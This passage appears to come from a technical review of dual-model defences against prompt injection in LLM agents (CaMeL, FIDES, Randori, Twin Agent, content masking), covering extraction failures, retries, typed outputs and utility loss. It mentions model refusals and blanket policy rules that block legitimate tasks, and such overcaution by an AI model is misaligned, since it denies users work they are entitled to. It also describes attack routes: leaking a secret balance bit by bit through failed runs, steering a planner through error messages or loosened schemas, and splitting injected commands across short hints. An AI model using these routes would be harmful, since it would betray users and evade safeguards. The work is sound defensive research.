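A developer who records only first attempts can't distinguish the two cases. On the second attempt, 10% of the retried calls fail in the independent case and about 44% fail in the other. A developer who also recorded this failure rate could tell whether more retries are worthwhile or whether someone should look at the schemas.

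The difference grows over a whole task. If a task needs five extraction calls and 4% of calls fail however often the agent retries them, about 18% of tasks will include at least one such call.

### What Verma's models did with another attempt

The best data on retries come from work on structured output in general. In Verma's experiment, 704 first attempts failed, and up to three retries produced a valid reply in 679 of those cases.

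For models other than Claude Haiku 4.5, the retry loop repaired 228 of 229 runs. In the remaining run, GPT-4o mini broke an identifier rule that the prompt didn't include, and it used up its attempts even though the error messages included the required pattern.

Haiku put all 475 of its first attempts inside code fences. On the second attempt, 240 replies passed and 165 still had a fence, but no later attempts did. The loop repaired 451 of the 475. The other 24 used up every attempt, and all ended on a length limit. They make up about 5% of Haiku's calls, close to the 4% in the example above.

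In each of those 24 cases, the field that was too long at the end had been too long from the start, but the errors for the fenced replies didn't mention length. In 23 of the cases, Haiku received two parse errors and then one length error before its last attempt, so it used most of its chances to correct the reply on fixing the fence.

Across all the models, 354 of 1,101 retry messages (32.2%) reported only a parse error even though the reply inside the fence already broke the schema. Haiku accounted for 350 of them. Verma proposes removing the fence before validation so that the message reports the underlying violation, but did not test this. It could save an attempt or two, but in all 24 failures Haiku received the length error and still wrote too much.

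The experiment also can't separate the value of the error message from the value of trying again, because every retry included the message. Verma ran four of the nine models at temperature zero, where a model usually gives the same reply to the same prompt, so retrying them without new information would probably have achieved little.

A quarantined model could use the same retry loop, and its isolation gives no reason to expect worse results on harmless text. With constrained decoding, the model would mostly have to fix violations of rules that the decoding engine doesn't enforce.

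The retry loop should stop when the model answers that it has insufficient information, because a correct abstention doesn't need repair. If the schema has no such answer, every retry message pressures the model to give a value after it has refused. Some of the refusals that Usman observed might then become made-up values, though this is an inference.

### What the planner learns from a failed run

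CaMeL's retry loop is ordinary Python code outside the interpreter that tracks secret and untrusted values. Garby and colleagues point out that the loop can therefore leak information through the pattern of failed runs, even if nobody reads an error message.

Suppose a bank balance is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and a program sends an email only if the balance is above 511. The security policy blocks the email because the decision to send it depends on the balance, which is secret. So the run fails if the balance is above 511 and finishes normally otherwise, which reveals one bit. Most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of one bit per run. But a loop that picks each new threshold based on the last result can find the exact balance in ten runs.

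To exploit this, an attacker has to get the planner to write those programs, but the planner doesn't read the attacker's text. The example shows a gap in the guarantee more than it shows an easy attack.

The writer of an email may be able to decide whether an extraction call fails, and so influence what the planner does next. The planner may write a new program in response to an error that the email caused, but CaMeL starts each new attempt with no record that untrusted data affected it. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL censors its error messages to limit this influence, but without a formal guarantee.

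If a censored error message contains one of five error types and one of four field names, there are 20 possible messages, so each carries at most 4.3 bits to the planner. Three failed runs carry about 13 bits, which is far too little to spell out a command, but an attacker may not need one. An email that repeatedly makes the `address` field fail might lead the planner to replace `EmailStr` with plain text, which accepts anything. No experiment here measured such an attack, but a developer can block it by not letting the planner loosen a schema after a failure.

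### Agents that never retry on live data

Peters-Gill and colleagues avoid the leak by not retrying failed programs. Their planner can still write a second attempt into the program before it runs. In the Chiller 6 example, if the agent that relates sensors to failures returns an error, the orchestrator's program sends that agent a broader question that doesn't depend on the list of sensors.

The planner wrote both questions before any agent read data, so an attacker who causes the error can only choose between them. But this helps only with failures the planner foresees.

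In Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planner first tests its programs on mock data. Tools that would send money or change a password do nothing, and the file reader always returns the same placeholder sentence. If a program fails, the planner sees the error and tries again. Since the error comes from made-up data, it can't contain an attacker's words or reveal a secret. Once a program works, the planner writes a final version, and the agent runs that on the real account.

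Practice runs can expose a misspelled field name or a branch that crashes, but they can't show that the real email lacks Bob's address or that the real address is longer than the schema allows. The final version may also contain new mistakes, because the planner writes it after the practice runs and the agent checks only that it parses.

Garby and colleagues compared Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75.0% and CaMeL without its policy checks completed 66.7%. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 64.6% and CaMeL 70.8%. The confidence intervals extend about 20 points either way, and the two agents differ in much more than their retries. The results therefore don't suggest that giving up live retries greatly reduces task completion, but they are too imprecise to rule out a loss of several points.

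### A fixed set of answers

A system can also hide failures from the planner altogether. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running agents. In one example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A small program gives each report to a fresh model with no access to the project or the network, and asks whether the report describes a fault in the parser. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear", and turns every other reply, and every failure or timeout, into "unclear".

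The agent that acts on the report receives one of three words, so the report's author can influence it by at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) per call. Eisenach and colleagues add the condition that the call's timing and failures carry no further information.

The price is that the agent can't tell a timeout, which a retry might fix, from a report that really is unclear. The program could retry timeouts and malformed replies itself before it returns a word. Where it does so affects the bound:

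- If the program makes up to four attempts and returns only the final word, there are still three possible outcomes, and the limit stays at 1.6 bits.
- If the agent sees each "unclear" and decides to ask again, up to four times, it can receive "yes" or "no" on any of four attempts, or "unclear" every time. That makes nine outcomes, or about 3.2 bits.

The first arrangement is better because the agent benefits from the retries without learning how many there were. But the program must also hide the delay, for example by always returning after a fixed time.

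### When an agent can see its own mistake

An ordinary agent reads the result of each tool call, including any error, and can correct the call on its next turn. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works on AgentDojo when a hardware fault has damaged the model. For each damaged run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight.

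Qwen3.6-27B still completed the user's task in 24.4% of runs with a malformed tool call, Qwen3.8-27B in 25.9% and Granite4.1-30B in 3.3%. No agent recovered from a token storm, Rubey and colleagues' term for a model repeating one token until it reaches its output limit. AgentDojo treats such a turn as making no progress and ends the run.

These rates are probably lower than a healthy agent would achieve. The damage lasted for the whole run, so the model that garbled a call was still damaged when it tried to repair it. A recovery also counted only if the agent completed the task, and in one comparison even the undamaged Qwen3.6 completed only 56% of tasks. The Granite figure is based on few runs, since only 2.3% of its damaged runs contained a malformed call. Verma's 679 repairs out of 704 are a better guide to ordinary formatting mistakes, although those models only had to produce a valid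 reply, not complete a task.

How the agents recovered is more informative for dual-model designs than the rates. Some agents noticed that the change they wanted had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's schema and found the mismatch.

A quarantined model can do the second of these, because it is allowed to see both its own reply and the schema. Noticing that nothing changed is harder in a dual-model agent, because the planner would have to read the state of the mailbox or account, which may contain untrusted text. The planner can read that state only through another extraction call or a trusted part of a tool's result, and a CaMeL planner has to include the check in its program beforehand.

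### Repeated actions and cost

An extraction call changes nothing outside the agent, so the software can repeat it freely. Running a whole program again is riskier. Consider a program that pays the rent and then looks for a receipt number in the landlord's reply:

```
send_money(to=landlord, amount=900)
mail = newest_email(sender="landlord")
receipt = ask_quarantined("What is the receipt number?",
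                          text=mail, schema=ReceiptNumber)
```

If an extraction fails after the agent has paid the rent, and the agent restarts from the beginning, it pays the rent again. Garby and colleagues list such repeated side effects among the risks of CaMeL's retry loop. Randori avoids them by retrying before the real run.

A planner can reduce the risk by putting extraction calls before actions, but here the receipt doesn't exist until the payment has gone through. The agent therefore needs a record of completed actions so that it can skip them when retrying. L3M logs each action before starting it, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the system can crash after the action and before recording its result. The agent must then find out what happened, or use a tool that recognises and ignores repeated requests.

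Running the program again also repeats calls that already succeeded. Suppose a program makes five extraction calls, each of which fails independently 10% of the time. Retrying only the failed calls takes an average of 5.6 calls to get all five values. Starting over after every failure takes an average of 6.9, not counting any planner calls needed to write a new program.

In Verma's experiment, where a perfect run takes three attempts, most models needed between 3.1 and 3.8 attempts per completed run. Haiku needed 9.4, counting the attempts in runs that never finished. Later attempts also cost more, because each request includes the previous replies and errors. For a quarantined model, each request would also include the email again.

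A few runaway replies, or token storms, can use more tokens than many ordinary retries. Across the three benchmarks that Rubey and colleagues used, hardware faults raised Qwen3.6's output by 38.0%, and runs with token storms produced 96.0% of the extra tokens. Most extraction calls return an address, a date or a single word, so a low limit on reply length would stop a token storm early with almost no effect on normal calls.

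## Answers that fit none of the permitted types

Some extraction calls fail even though the quarantined model has interpreted the text correctly. Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with a colleague's email, which reads "Please do what we agreed for Lisbon, but find a hotel nearer the station this time." The planner needs a description of the colleague's request before it can choose a tool. That description is a sentence, and the planner isn't allowed to receive sentences from an email. A retry would produce the same sentence, and constrained decoding would force the model to replace it with a number or a Boolean that leaves out most of the meaning.

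### When the planner has to read the answer

This problem arises only if the planner must read the free text. In the FIDES example of a meeting request, the planner reads only a Boolean. The event details can include free text because the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

A Boolean is enough there because the planner has only two options. For a wider choice, Costa and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model pick from a list of tasks the planner can perform, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. The planner has to know the list in advance, and the Lisbon email fits none of these tasks.

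FIDES makes the type of a value part of its security label. A yes-or-no answer about an email might have the label "untrusted, public, Boolean". A policy can let the planner create a calendar event after opening that value, but not after opening an untrusted string. If the agent combines a Boolean with a string, the result counts as a string, because a string can carry more information.

However, the labels do not track the total amount of information. Under the published rule, two Booleans combined still count as a Boolean, although together they carry two bits. A planner that opened 40 yes-or-no answers could receive 40 bits while its label remained "Boolean". A FIDES policy that trusts Booleans would therefore also need to limit the number of questions.

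A policy can also block the use of free text that the planner never opens. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool whose message may depend on a web search but whose recipient must come from a trusted source. Under that policy, an agent could not send the message to an address from an untrusted email, even if the quarantined model had extracted it accurately.

To see how often the planner needs to read something, we can use Costa and colleagues' classification of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

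| What the task needs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No model has to read hidden text | 26 |
| The quarantined model reads it, and the planner passes the answer on unopened | 51 |
| The planner must learn something from the data before it can choose its next step | 20 |

The lack of a suitable type can stop the planner from choosing its next step in at most about a fifth of the tasks, and some of those need only a yes-or-no answer. Of the 20 tasks, 16 are in the banking and Slack settings. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A FIDES planner can open the file, but the policies then block the payment or account change described in the file.

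### Replacing sentences with numbers and choices

Jacob and colleagues built three agents for jobs in which the planner has to learn from untrusted text. They tested each agent with the full text and with only their four permitted types. These are measurements in dual-model agents:

| Agent and model | Untrusted text | What the planner receives | Utility with full text | Utility with restricted types |
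|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | product reviews | median scores for support and relevance, and the number of reviews | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | an email thread | a list of time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | a bug report | the kind of bug, the size of the fix, and relevant files and line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% |

With the full text, the attacks succeeded in 31.7%, 63.0% and 98.9% of cases respectively. With restricted types, none did.

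The shopping result is weak evidence that two integers can replace a review. The test has 500 requests for products with particular attributes and prices, and the agent succeeds if it buys a product that fully matches. The original test environment has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. An agent that ignored the reviews could probably have done about as well. A shopper also couldn't learn from a support score of 7 whether a shoe runs small.

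The calendar test depends more on the untrusted text, because the planner needs the other person's availability to find a suitable time. The quarantined model returned that person's suggested times as a list of slots, and put the meeting's description and location in a variable that the planner couldn't read. Utility was essentially unchanged, with a difference of one percentage point, or one thread out of 100.

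The simulated calendars covered one week in one-hour slots, so a slot could represent any available time. But real people also write things like "Thursday, if my flight lands on time". The quarantined model could return the Thursday slot without the condition or omit the slot entirely, and either reply would pass validation.

### Why bug reports lose more

A bug report is much harder to convert. Jacob and colleagues used two methods to turn free text into a choice.

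File names are strings, which the quarantined agent isn't allowed to return. The software therefore sorts and numbers the repository's files before the run. The agent returns the file's number and the numbers of the first and last lines of the relevant code, and the software looks up the file name. The agent also chooses a category for the bug from about 50 options, such as "off-by-one bug" or "race condition".

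The second method produces the plan for fixing the bug. A planning agent receives these values but not the report, explores a clean copy of the code and writes three plans in prose. A quarantined judge that has read the report compares the plans and returns the number of the best one. The chosen plan can safely contain free text because the planning agent never read the report. A third agent then uses the plan to repair the code.

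Even with both methods, the agent fixed only 81 of 180 bugs, compared with 123 when it could read the reports. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. That seems plausible, because a line number can show where a fault is but not what the program should have printed. The judge can reject a plan that misunderstands the bug, but if all three plans misunderstand it, the judge can't explain what is wrong.

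The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the types. The defended agent also has more stages, and an error in an early stage can carry into later ones. For example, the quarantined agent may name the wrong file even though the schema allows the right one. A test that gave the same sequence of agents an unrestricted summary would help separate these causes.

Jacob and colleagues argue that 45.0% is still substantial, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 48.0% on the benchmark their bugs came from. It is more useful to compare the same model on the same bugs with and without the defence, which lowered its score by 23.3 percentage points.

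Jacob and colleagues tested versions of the schema on a separate set of 52 bugs before settling on the final design. A planner that writes its schema during a task cannot test it this way first and would probably lose more.

### Choosing the type during the task

Untrusted Content Masking, a defence for web agents from July 2026, lets the planner choose types as it works. A web agent has to look at a page before it can click anything, but the page mixes the site's own buttons with text from third parties. The defence replaces the third-party text with placeholders such as `merchant-name:3`. In the main experiments, labels in the page's code marked which parts to hide.

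The planner can ask a quarantined model about any placeholder and must choose one of five return types:

| Type | What the planner must specify |
|---|---|
| Boolean | nothing further |
| integer | a minimum and a maximum |
| decimal number | a minimum and a maximum |
| enumeration (a choice from a fixed list) | up to ten options |
| date | nothing further |

The quarantined model writes one to three sentences of reasoning and then its answer. The software passes on only the answer, and only if it parses as the requested type. For an enumeration, the model can return null if it can't tell which option is right.

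The planner may query each placeholder at most five times per task. This limit addresses the gap in FIDES's labels, where the type stays the same however many questions the planner asks. Without a limit, a planner could work out a hidden name one letter at a time, and an attacker could use the same method to pass the planner a sentence. Five choices among ten options carry at most about 17 bits, or slightly more if null counts as an eleventh option. Integers can carry more, depending on the range the planner sets.

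The developers built ten websites, including a bank, a forum, a job board and an email service, with ten tasks on each. Half the tasks required hidden content. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as planners. Utility was about the same with and without masking.

The five types are enough for some of these tasks. In one, the user wants to reply to Alice Johnson's email about lunch. The planner can't read the senders' names, but it already knows the name it is looking for, so it can ask whether each email is from her. In another, the planner has to count the numbered steps in an article about chemical spills, and the answer is an integer. Neither task requires text that the planner doesn't already have.

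### Where GitLab needed free text

The developers also tested the defence on GitLab, a widely used site for managing software projects, with 41 kinds of task from the WebArena benchmark. The agents still completed most of them, but somewhat fewer than without the defence. The planners declared four kinds of task unsolvable:

- change a project website's title in its code
- find the email address or another detail of the person with the most commits (recorded code changes) to a branch
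- find the first name and surname of a project's most frequent contributor
- list the names or other details of a project's top three contributors

All four kinds of task require text from hidden parts of the page, and they make up about 10% of the 41 kinds. A better quarantined model could not have completed them under the five permitted types. The model could read the contributor's name, but none of those types allowed it to return the name.

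To recover these tasks, the developers added a second stage in which a planner that has declared a task unsolvable can ask the quarantined model for a string. The user sees the question, the hidden text and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer before it reaches the planner. With this stage, the agents completed as many GitLab tasks as undefended agents did. This is good evidence that the restriction on strings had caused the loss, since the planner still could not see the hidden parts of the page.

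The security of this second stage depends on the user noticing an injection. Users can reasonably be expected to notice one in a contributor's name, where a command would look out of place, but less so in a long summary or in the thirtieth request of the day. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Asking for approval is practical for an agent that needs a string in one task out of ten, but an assistant that mostly answers questions about emails would have to ask all the time.

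Masking moderately raised the median cost of model use on GitLab. With the defence in place, Sonnet 4.6 cost less per task than Sonnet 4.5. The most expensive cases were unsolved tasks in which the agent used up all 120 steps. The agent may run this long partly because its planner is instructed to keep trying unless it is certain that it can't extract the information. The planner gets no reminder until step 110 that it may give up.

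The planner could avoid much of that overhead by checking the list of permitted types first. If it needs a stranger's name, which none of those types can hold, it could request a string immediately. But a planner with easy access to strings might request them when a Boolean would do, and the user would then have to approve more requests.

On the custom sites, masking made some forum and shop tasks cheaper with Sonnet 4.5 because it removed clutter from the page.

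### What a narrow type costs

Models seldom violate narrow types, as Verma's counts suggest, and an attacker can pass little information through them. L3M's choice of "yes", "no" or "unclear" has both advantages, but a planner that receives only those words cannot act on anything it did not ask about.

Masking does little harm when the next step depends on the answer to a question known in advance. In another GitLab test, the agent had to read a report and post one of two comments, depending on whether the report mentioned critical data loss, so the planner needed only one bit of information. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task every time with and without masking, and masking reduced the attack success rate from 17% to zero.

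A narrow type can also require many more extraction calls, and small error rates can add up across them. Suppose the user wants to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles", and the planner has a list of 20 projects whose names are hidden from it. It sends the quarantined model the question "Is this project called dotfiles?" for each project in turn and stops at the first yes. If the quarantined model wrongly returns yes 1% of the time and the right project is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the planner stops at a wrong project about 9% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and a model should rarely misread so short a name.

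Untrusted Content Masking describes a deliberate version of this error, assuming an attacker who can make the quarantined model return any value of the right type. If the attacker's project comes first in the list and the model returns yes, the planner invites Marko to the wrong project. The paper suggests asking about all the candidates and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. The same check would catch many accidental errors, but it would take 20 calls every time.

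The user has already supplied the name, so ordinary software could compare it with each hidden name and return the matching project's number without using the model. This would be exact and take little compute, but it works only if the user's wording matches the text.

### Short hints instead of fixed types

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) propose allowing some free text but keeping it very short. They present this as a way to avoid the loss of utility in type-restricted agents, which Dennis Jacob also worked on.

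They argue that a restricted summary has to compress everything the quarantined model has read, although the planner may need only a small part of it for its next decision. Untrusted text often mixes relevant and irrelevant details, so it is hard to design one format that keeps the right ones. In a bug report, for instance, the agent may need the file name at the first step and the expected output only after it has found the fault. A designer who tries to include everything that might matter ends up with a complicated format made for one kind of task.

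The Twin Agent system consists of two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text, but only the Safe Agent, which doesn't see that text, can carry out privileged actions. Before each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and can send it a short hint about what to do next.

Because the Explore Agent knows the Safe Agent's history, it can leave out whatever the Safe Agent already knows. Hu and colleagues compare this to residual coding, a form of compression that stores only the difference from what the receiver can already predict. They state the aim as a constrained minimisation:

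minimise D(action with the hint, action with the full text), subject to length of hint ≤ b

Here D measures how different the two actions are, and b is the length limit. The system doesn't compute this minimum. It prompts the Explore Agent to send only missing, relevant information within the limit.

For bug fixing, the Safe Agent can read the code, edit it and run commands, but can't read the bug report. Both agents see the output of each command. If the Safe Agent has already opened the right file, the next hint can describe the output that the user expected. None of the types in Jacob and colleagues' schema could express that description.

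Hu and colleagues report that Twin Agent kept utility high and prevented prompt injection attacks on bug-fixing tasks, AgentDojo and another collection of tool-use tasks. They varied the length of the hints to measure how it affected utility and attacks.

The security of the hint mechanism depends on an assumption about current models, with no formal guarantee. Hu and colleagues observed that attacks on the latest models tend to need long injections, so they expect short ones to fail. The software truncates or blocks any hint over the length limit and blocks hints that a separate injection detector flags. However, Hu and colleagues describe detectors as vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

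A length limit may not be enough. Forty characters can hold a short command, and hints are supposed to suggest actions to the Safe Agent. "Run the tests in the auth folder first" and "Run the setup script from the site first" look equally ordinary. The limit also applies to each hint separately, so an attacker who controls the Explore Agent could spread an instruction over many steps. By contrast, a Boolean can't name a script even if the attacker controls every answer, though it can still lead the planner to choose the wrong branch.

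Hints also change how extraction fails. Almost any text is a valid hint, so wrong types and missing fields disappear, and the main remaining error is exceeding the length limit. Verma's models often exceeded such limits, and here cutting off the end of a hint could remove the one detail that mattered. The software can also check less, because it can reject a line number beyond the end of a file but has no comparable test for a hint that describes an expected output that isn't in the bug report.

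## How much of the utility loss extraction failures explain

No published experiment has measured how much of the utility gap extraction failures cause. Tests of dual-model agents show how many tasks depend on extraction, how large the whole gap is, and what researchers noticed in failed runs. These results suggest that planning mistakes have caused more task failures than extraction has, but they aren't enough to estimate a percentage.

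### How many tasks depend on extraction

An extraction failure can only ruin a task that needs extraction. The classification by Costa and colleagues divides AgentDojo's 97 tasks as follows in each setting:

| Setting | No model has to read hidden text | The quarantined model reads it, but the plan stays the same | The plan depends on the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 | 40 |
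| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| All | 26 | 51 | 20 | 97 |

In the 20 tasks whose plan depends on the data, a FIDES planner can either query the quarantined model or read the data itself. Extraction failures can therefore affect 51 to 71 tasks (53% to 73% of the benchmark), depending on how many of those 20 query the quarantined model.

The count depends on which data the agent hides. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack uses it. In the banking tasks, this rule hides a transaction's subject but leaves its amount and date visible. An agent that also hid the amounts would need more extraction calls for the same tasks.

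How much of the utility loss extraction failures explain also depends on how the planner writes its program. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some runs the planner wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so that the file's contents could determine which tools ran. This turns a task that seems to need a new plan into one that needs only extraction. With policy checks off, it also lets an attacker who controls the file choose the actions.

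Many tasks that depend on extraction still succeed. With o1, FIDES completed 75% of the travel tasks, all of which require a model to read hidden text. A version of the agent that could not read hidden text completed only 2%, so guesswork probably explains few of the successes. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o, with which FIDES completed 50% of the tasks and the version that could not read hidden text completed 43%.

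### FIDES with and without policy checks

With policy checks off, the utility gap contains only the cost of hiding data and working with what the quarantined model returns. These are the gaps for FIDES in percentage points, averaged over five runs in 2025:

| Setting | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 11.5 | −7.5 |
| Travel | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| Banking | 33.8 | 17.4 |
| Slack | 29.5 | 8.6 |
| Average of the four settings | 23.7 | 6.3 |
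| Average weighted by number of tasks | 20.8 | 3.1 |

Costa and colleagues report the unweighted averages; the weighted averages are shares of all 97 tasks. Neither average for o1 is an upper bound on extraction losses, because FIDES outperformed the undefended agent in the workspace setting, and that gain offsets losses in the other settings.

The difference between GPT-4o's and o1's results suggests that poor planning contributes to the utility loss. The undefended agent scored about 84% on average with either model, so o1 was no better at the tasks themselves, but FIDES scored 17 points higher with o1. Costa and colleagues attribute this gain to o1's better understanding of variables and queries. They do not specify whether o1 also replaced GPT-4o as the quarantined model, so better extraction may have contributed.

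However, GPT-4o's reading ability was probably not the main obstacle, because as an undefended agent it read the same emails and files and still completed most tasks. A quarantined GPT-4o can read equally well, but it sees only the planner's question, so it may lack context that the undefended agent has.

The pattern across settings gives weaker support to the same view. If reading hidden text were the main difficulty, the gap should be largest in travel, where every task requires it. With both models, the gap was larger in banking and Slack, where the plan depends on the data in over 40% of tasks. But there are only four settings, and undefended GPT-4o completed 70% of tasks in travel, compared with over 93% in banking and Slack, which left less room for a drop in travel.

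Costa and colleagues manually reviewed two different sets of GPT-4o runs. The inconsistent use of the quarantined model mentioned earlier occurred in runs with policy checks off, and it includes several kinds of fault. A badly worded question causes an extraction failure, but never asking the question or ignoring a correct answer is a planning mistake. The review does not report how often each fault occurred.

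With policy checks on, most failures were intended, because the policies blocked actions that depended on untrusted data. Other failures came from mixed-up variable names and unnecessary tool calls. In one Slack task, the planner fetched the list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. The list was untrusted, so fetching it restricted what the agent could do afterwards.

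The 23.7-point gap arose in runs where nothing blocked actions, so intended blocks cannot explain it. They do explain the further drop in FIDES's average score when the checks were turned on, which was about 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1. For o1, the checks lowered the score more than twice as much as hiding the data did, and a perfect quarantined model could recover little of the loss from the checks.

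Tallam and Miller (2025) similarly argue in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that many of CaMeL's remaining failures come from treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky. They propose letting read-only actions through after a basic check, asking for a light confirmation when the agent changes something in the user's own files, and keeping the full checks for emails and payments. An agent with blanket rules might refuse to file a document under a name it had extracted correctly, which would not be an extraction failure.

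Tallam and Miller don't count such failures, but other work supports the general point. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's utility collapsed when Garby and colleagues turned on its policy checks. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) argue that policies written in advance reduce utility when a task requires an action nobody anticipated.

Second-hand reports put CaMeL's overall utility on AgentDojo at 67% (Tallam and Miller) and 77% (Ma and colleagues). Neither figure comes with an undefended score from the same runs, so they do not show how much utility was lost or how much of the loss extraction failures explain. The closest available count of causes is a second-hand breakdown in Visual Summary, which attributes five of 34 failures to requests for missing data. Some of the 34 may be tasks that an undefended agent would also have failed.

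### CaMeL in teams of agents

Large gaps also appear when there are no policies to block anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams in which every agent ran its own copy of CaMeL with no security policies. The same model served as planner and quarantined model throughout. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench, and the gap in percentage points on both benchmarks:

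| Model | AssetOpsBench, no defence | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | Gap | Gap on MultiAgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 21.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 5.4 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 16.9 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 20.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 43.8 | 14.4 |

The average gap on AssetOpsBench was 21.6 points. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, averaged 13.4, but one had a gap of 21.4 and the other 5.4. Flash Lite's gap on MultiAgentDojo was small because it started from a low baseline, completing only 27.8% of the tasks without a defence.

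Refusals widen Fable 5's gap on MultiAgentDojo. On the 45 tasks without refusals, the gap was 6.7 points instead of 15.5. Better extraction or planning would not recover a task that the model refuses.

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the utility failures to CaMeL fixing its plan before it reads any data. Sometimes a tool's result shows that the task needs another step, which an undefended agent can add but a CaMeL program cannot. Even a perfect quarantined model would not help if the program never requests the information the task needs.

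Unchecked scope substitution, where a program carries on with data for the wrong machine or period, is harder to classify. The planner could have guarded against it by querying the quarantined model for the machine and period the data covered, then comparing the answer with the request. Researchers might therefore disagree about whether to count it as a planning mistake or an extraction failure. Peters-Gill and colleagues give no counts for either type of failure, and they do not report malformed or invented values separately.

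Their main AssetOpsBench results also leave out the tasks that would best test insufficient-information answers. They excluded 29 of the 141 tasks because the required data did not exist, for example because a sensor had no recorded readings. On those tasks, the language model judge would have been grading how well an agent reported an unavoidable failure. Excluding them makes sense for measuring task completion, but we can learn little from the 21.6-point gap about false values given in place of missing ones.

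### Changing only the quarantined model

Replacing the quarantined model while keeping the planner shows the effect of extraction more directly. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and returns the coordinates of buttons.

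They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The CaMeL results in this table come from 60 tasks, and "best of five" counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded:

| Quarantined model | Undefended, all OSWorld tasks | CaMeL, first attempt | CaMeL, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 24.4% | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA 32B | 28.7% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
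| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 38.3% | 68.3% |

With five attempts, the best and worst quarantined models differed by two tasks out of 60. Changing the planner made a much larger difference. With UI-TARS as the quarantined model, nine planners solved between 4 and 12 of 17 tasks. Foerster and colleagues conclude that utility depends mainly on planner quality. They report that the weaker planners left out branches for unexpected screens and lacked robust strategies for navigating complicated programs.

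This is the best evidence so far that planning matters more than extraction, but the choice of tasks favours that conclusion. UI-TARS had already solved all 60 tasks without a defence, so they contain few screens it could not read. Tasks chosen without regard to UI-TARS might have shown a larger benefit from a better quarantined model. The comparison would also not reveal any error that all three models make, such as misunderstanding the same vague question.

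Foerster and colleagues do not count extraction errors, but their vision model sometimes skipped ahead and returned coordinates for a different step from the one requested. They added another language model that compares the vision model's stated reasoning with the request and returns "FAIL" if the two do not match.

With UI-TARS and up to three attempts, success also rose from 11 to 35 of the 60 tasks when the planner received detailed guidance on observing the screen, checking it and then acting. But the version with this guidance also had a new function that calls a quarantined model to check a guess about the screen. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra extraction calls that caught earlier mistakes.

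A version based on FIDES, in which the planner chooses one step at a time and can see Boolean answers, solved 33.3% of the tasks on the first attempt and 66.7% within five attempts, no clear improvement on CaMeL. Letting the planner act step by step may not help much if it still can't see the screen.

The paper's headline figure is that CaMeL retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. It comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without a defence, and it allows five attempts. On the first attempt, the defended agent solved 28.4% of them. An undefended agent would probably also fail some of these tasks if it tried them again, so subtracting either figure from 100% would overstate the utility lost to the defence.

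Applying these results to agents that read email is an inference, because finding a button on a crowded screen is a different skill from finding an address in a message, and computer-use programs are much longer than email programs.

### How small error rates add up

Even rare extraction failures can matter in a long task. If each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the task needs all n calls to succeed, the probability that extraction ruins the task is

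1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 2% failure rate and five calls, this is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The table gives the share of tasks lost for other values:

| Failures per call | 1 call | 2 calls | 5 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 64.2% |

Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo contain 4.9 tool calls on average, while those written by their improved version for computer use contain 41.1. Not all of these are extraction calls, and roughly half of the steps in a computer-use program are fallbacks that never run. Five extraction calls would therefore be a lot for an AgentDojo task, but a computer-use task could conceivably make twenty.

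Failures are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few difficult tasks, they affect fewer tasks. With five calls per task and 2% of calls failing, the share of affected tasks can range from 2%, if every call in those tasks fails, to 10%, if no task has more than one failure. If failures were independent, the share would be near the top of this range.

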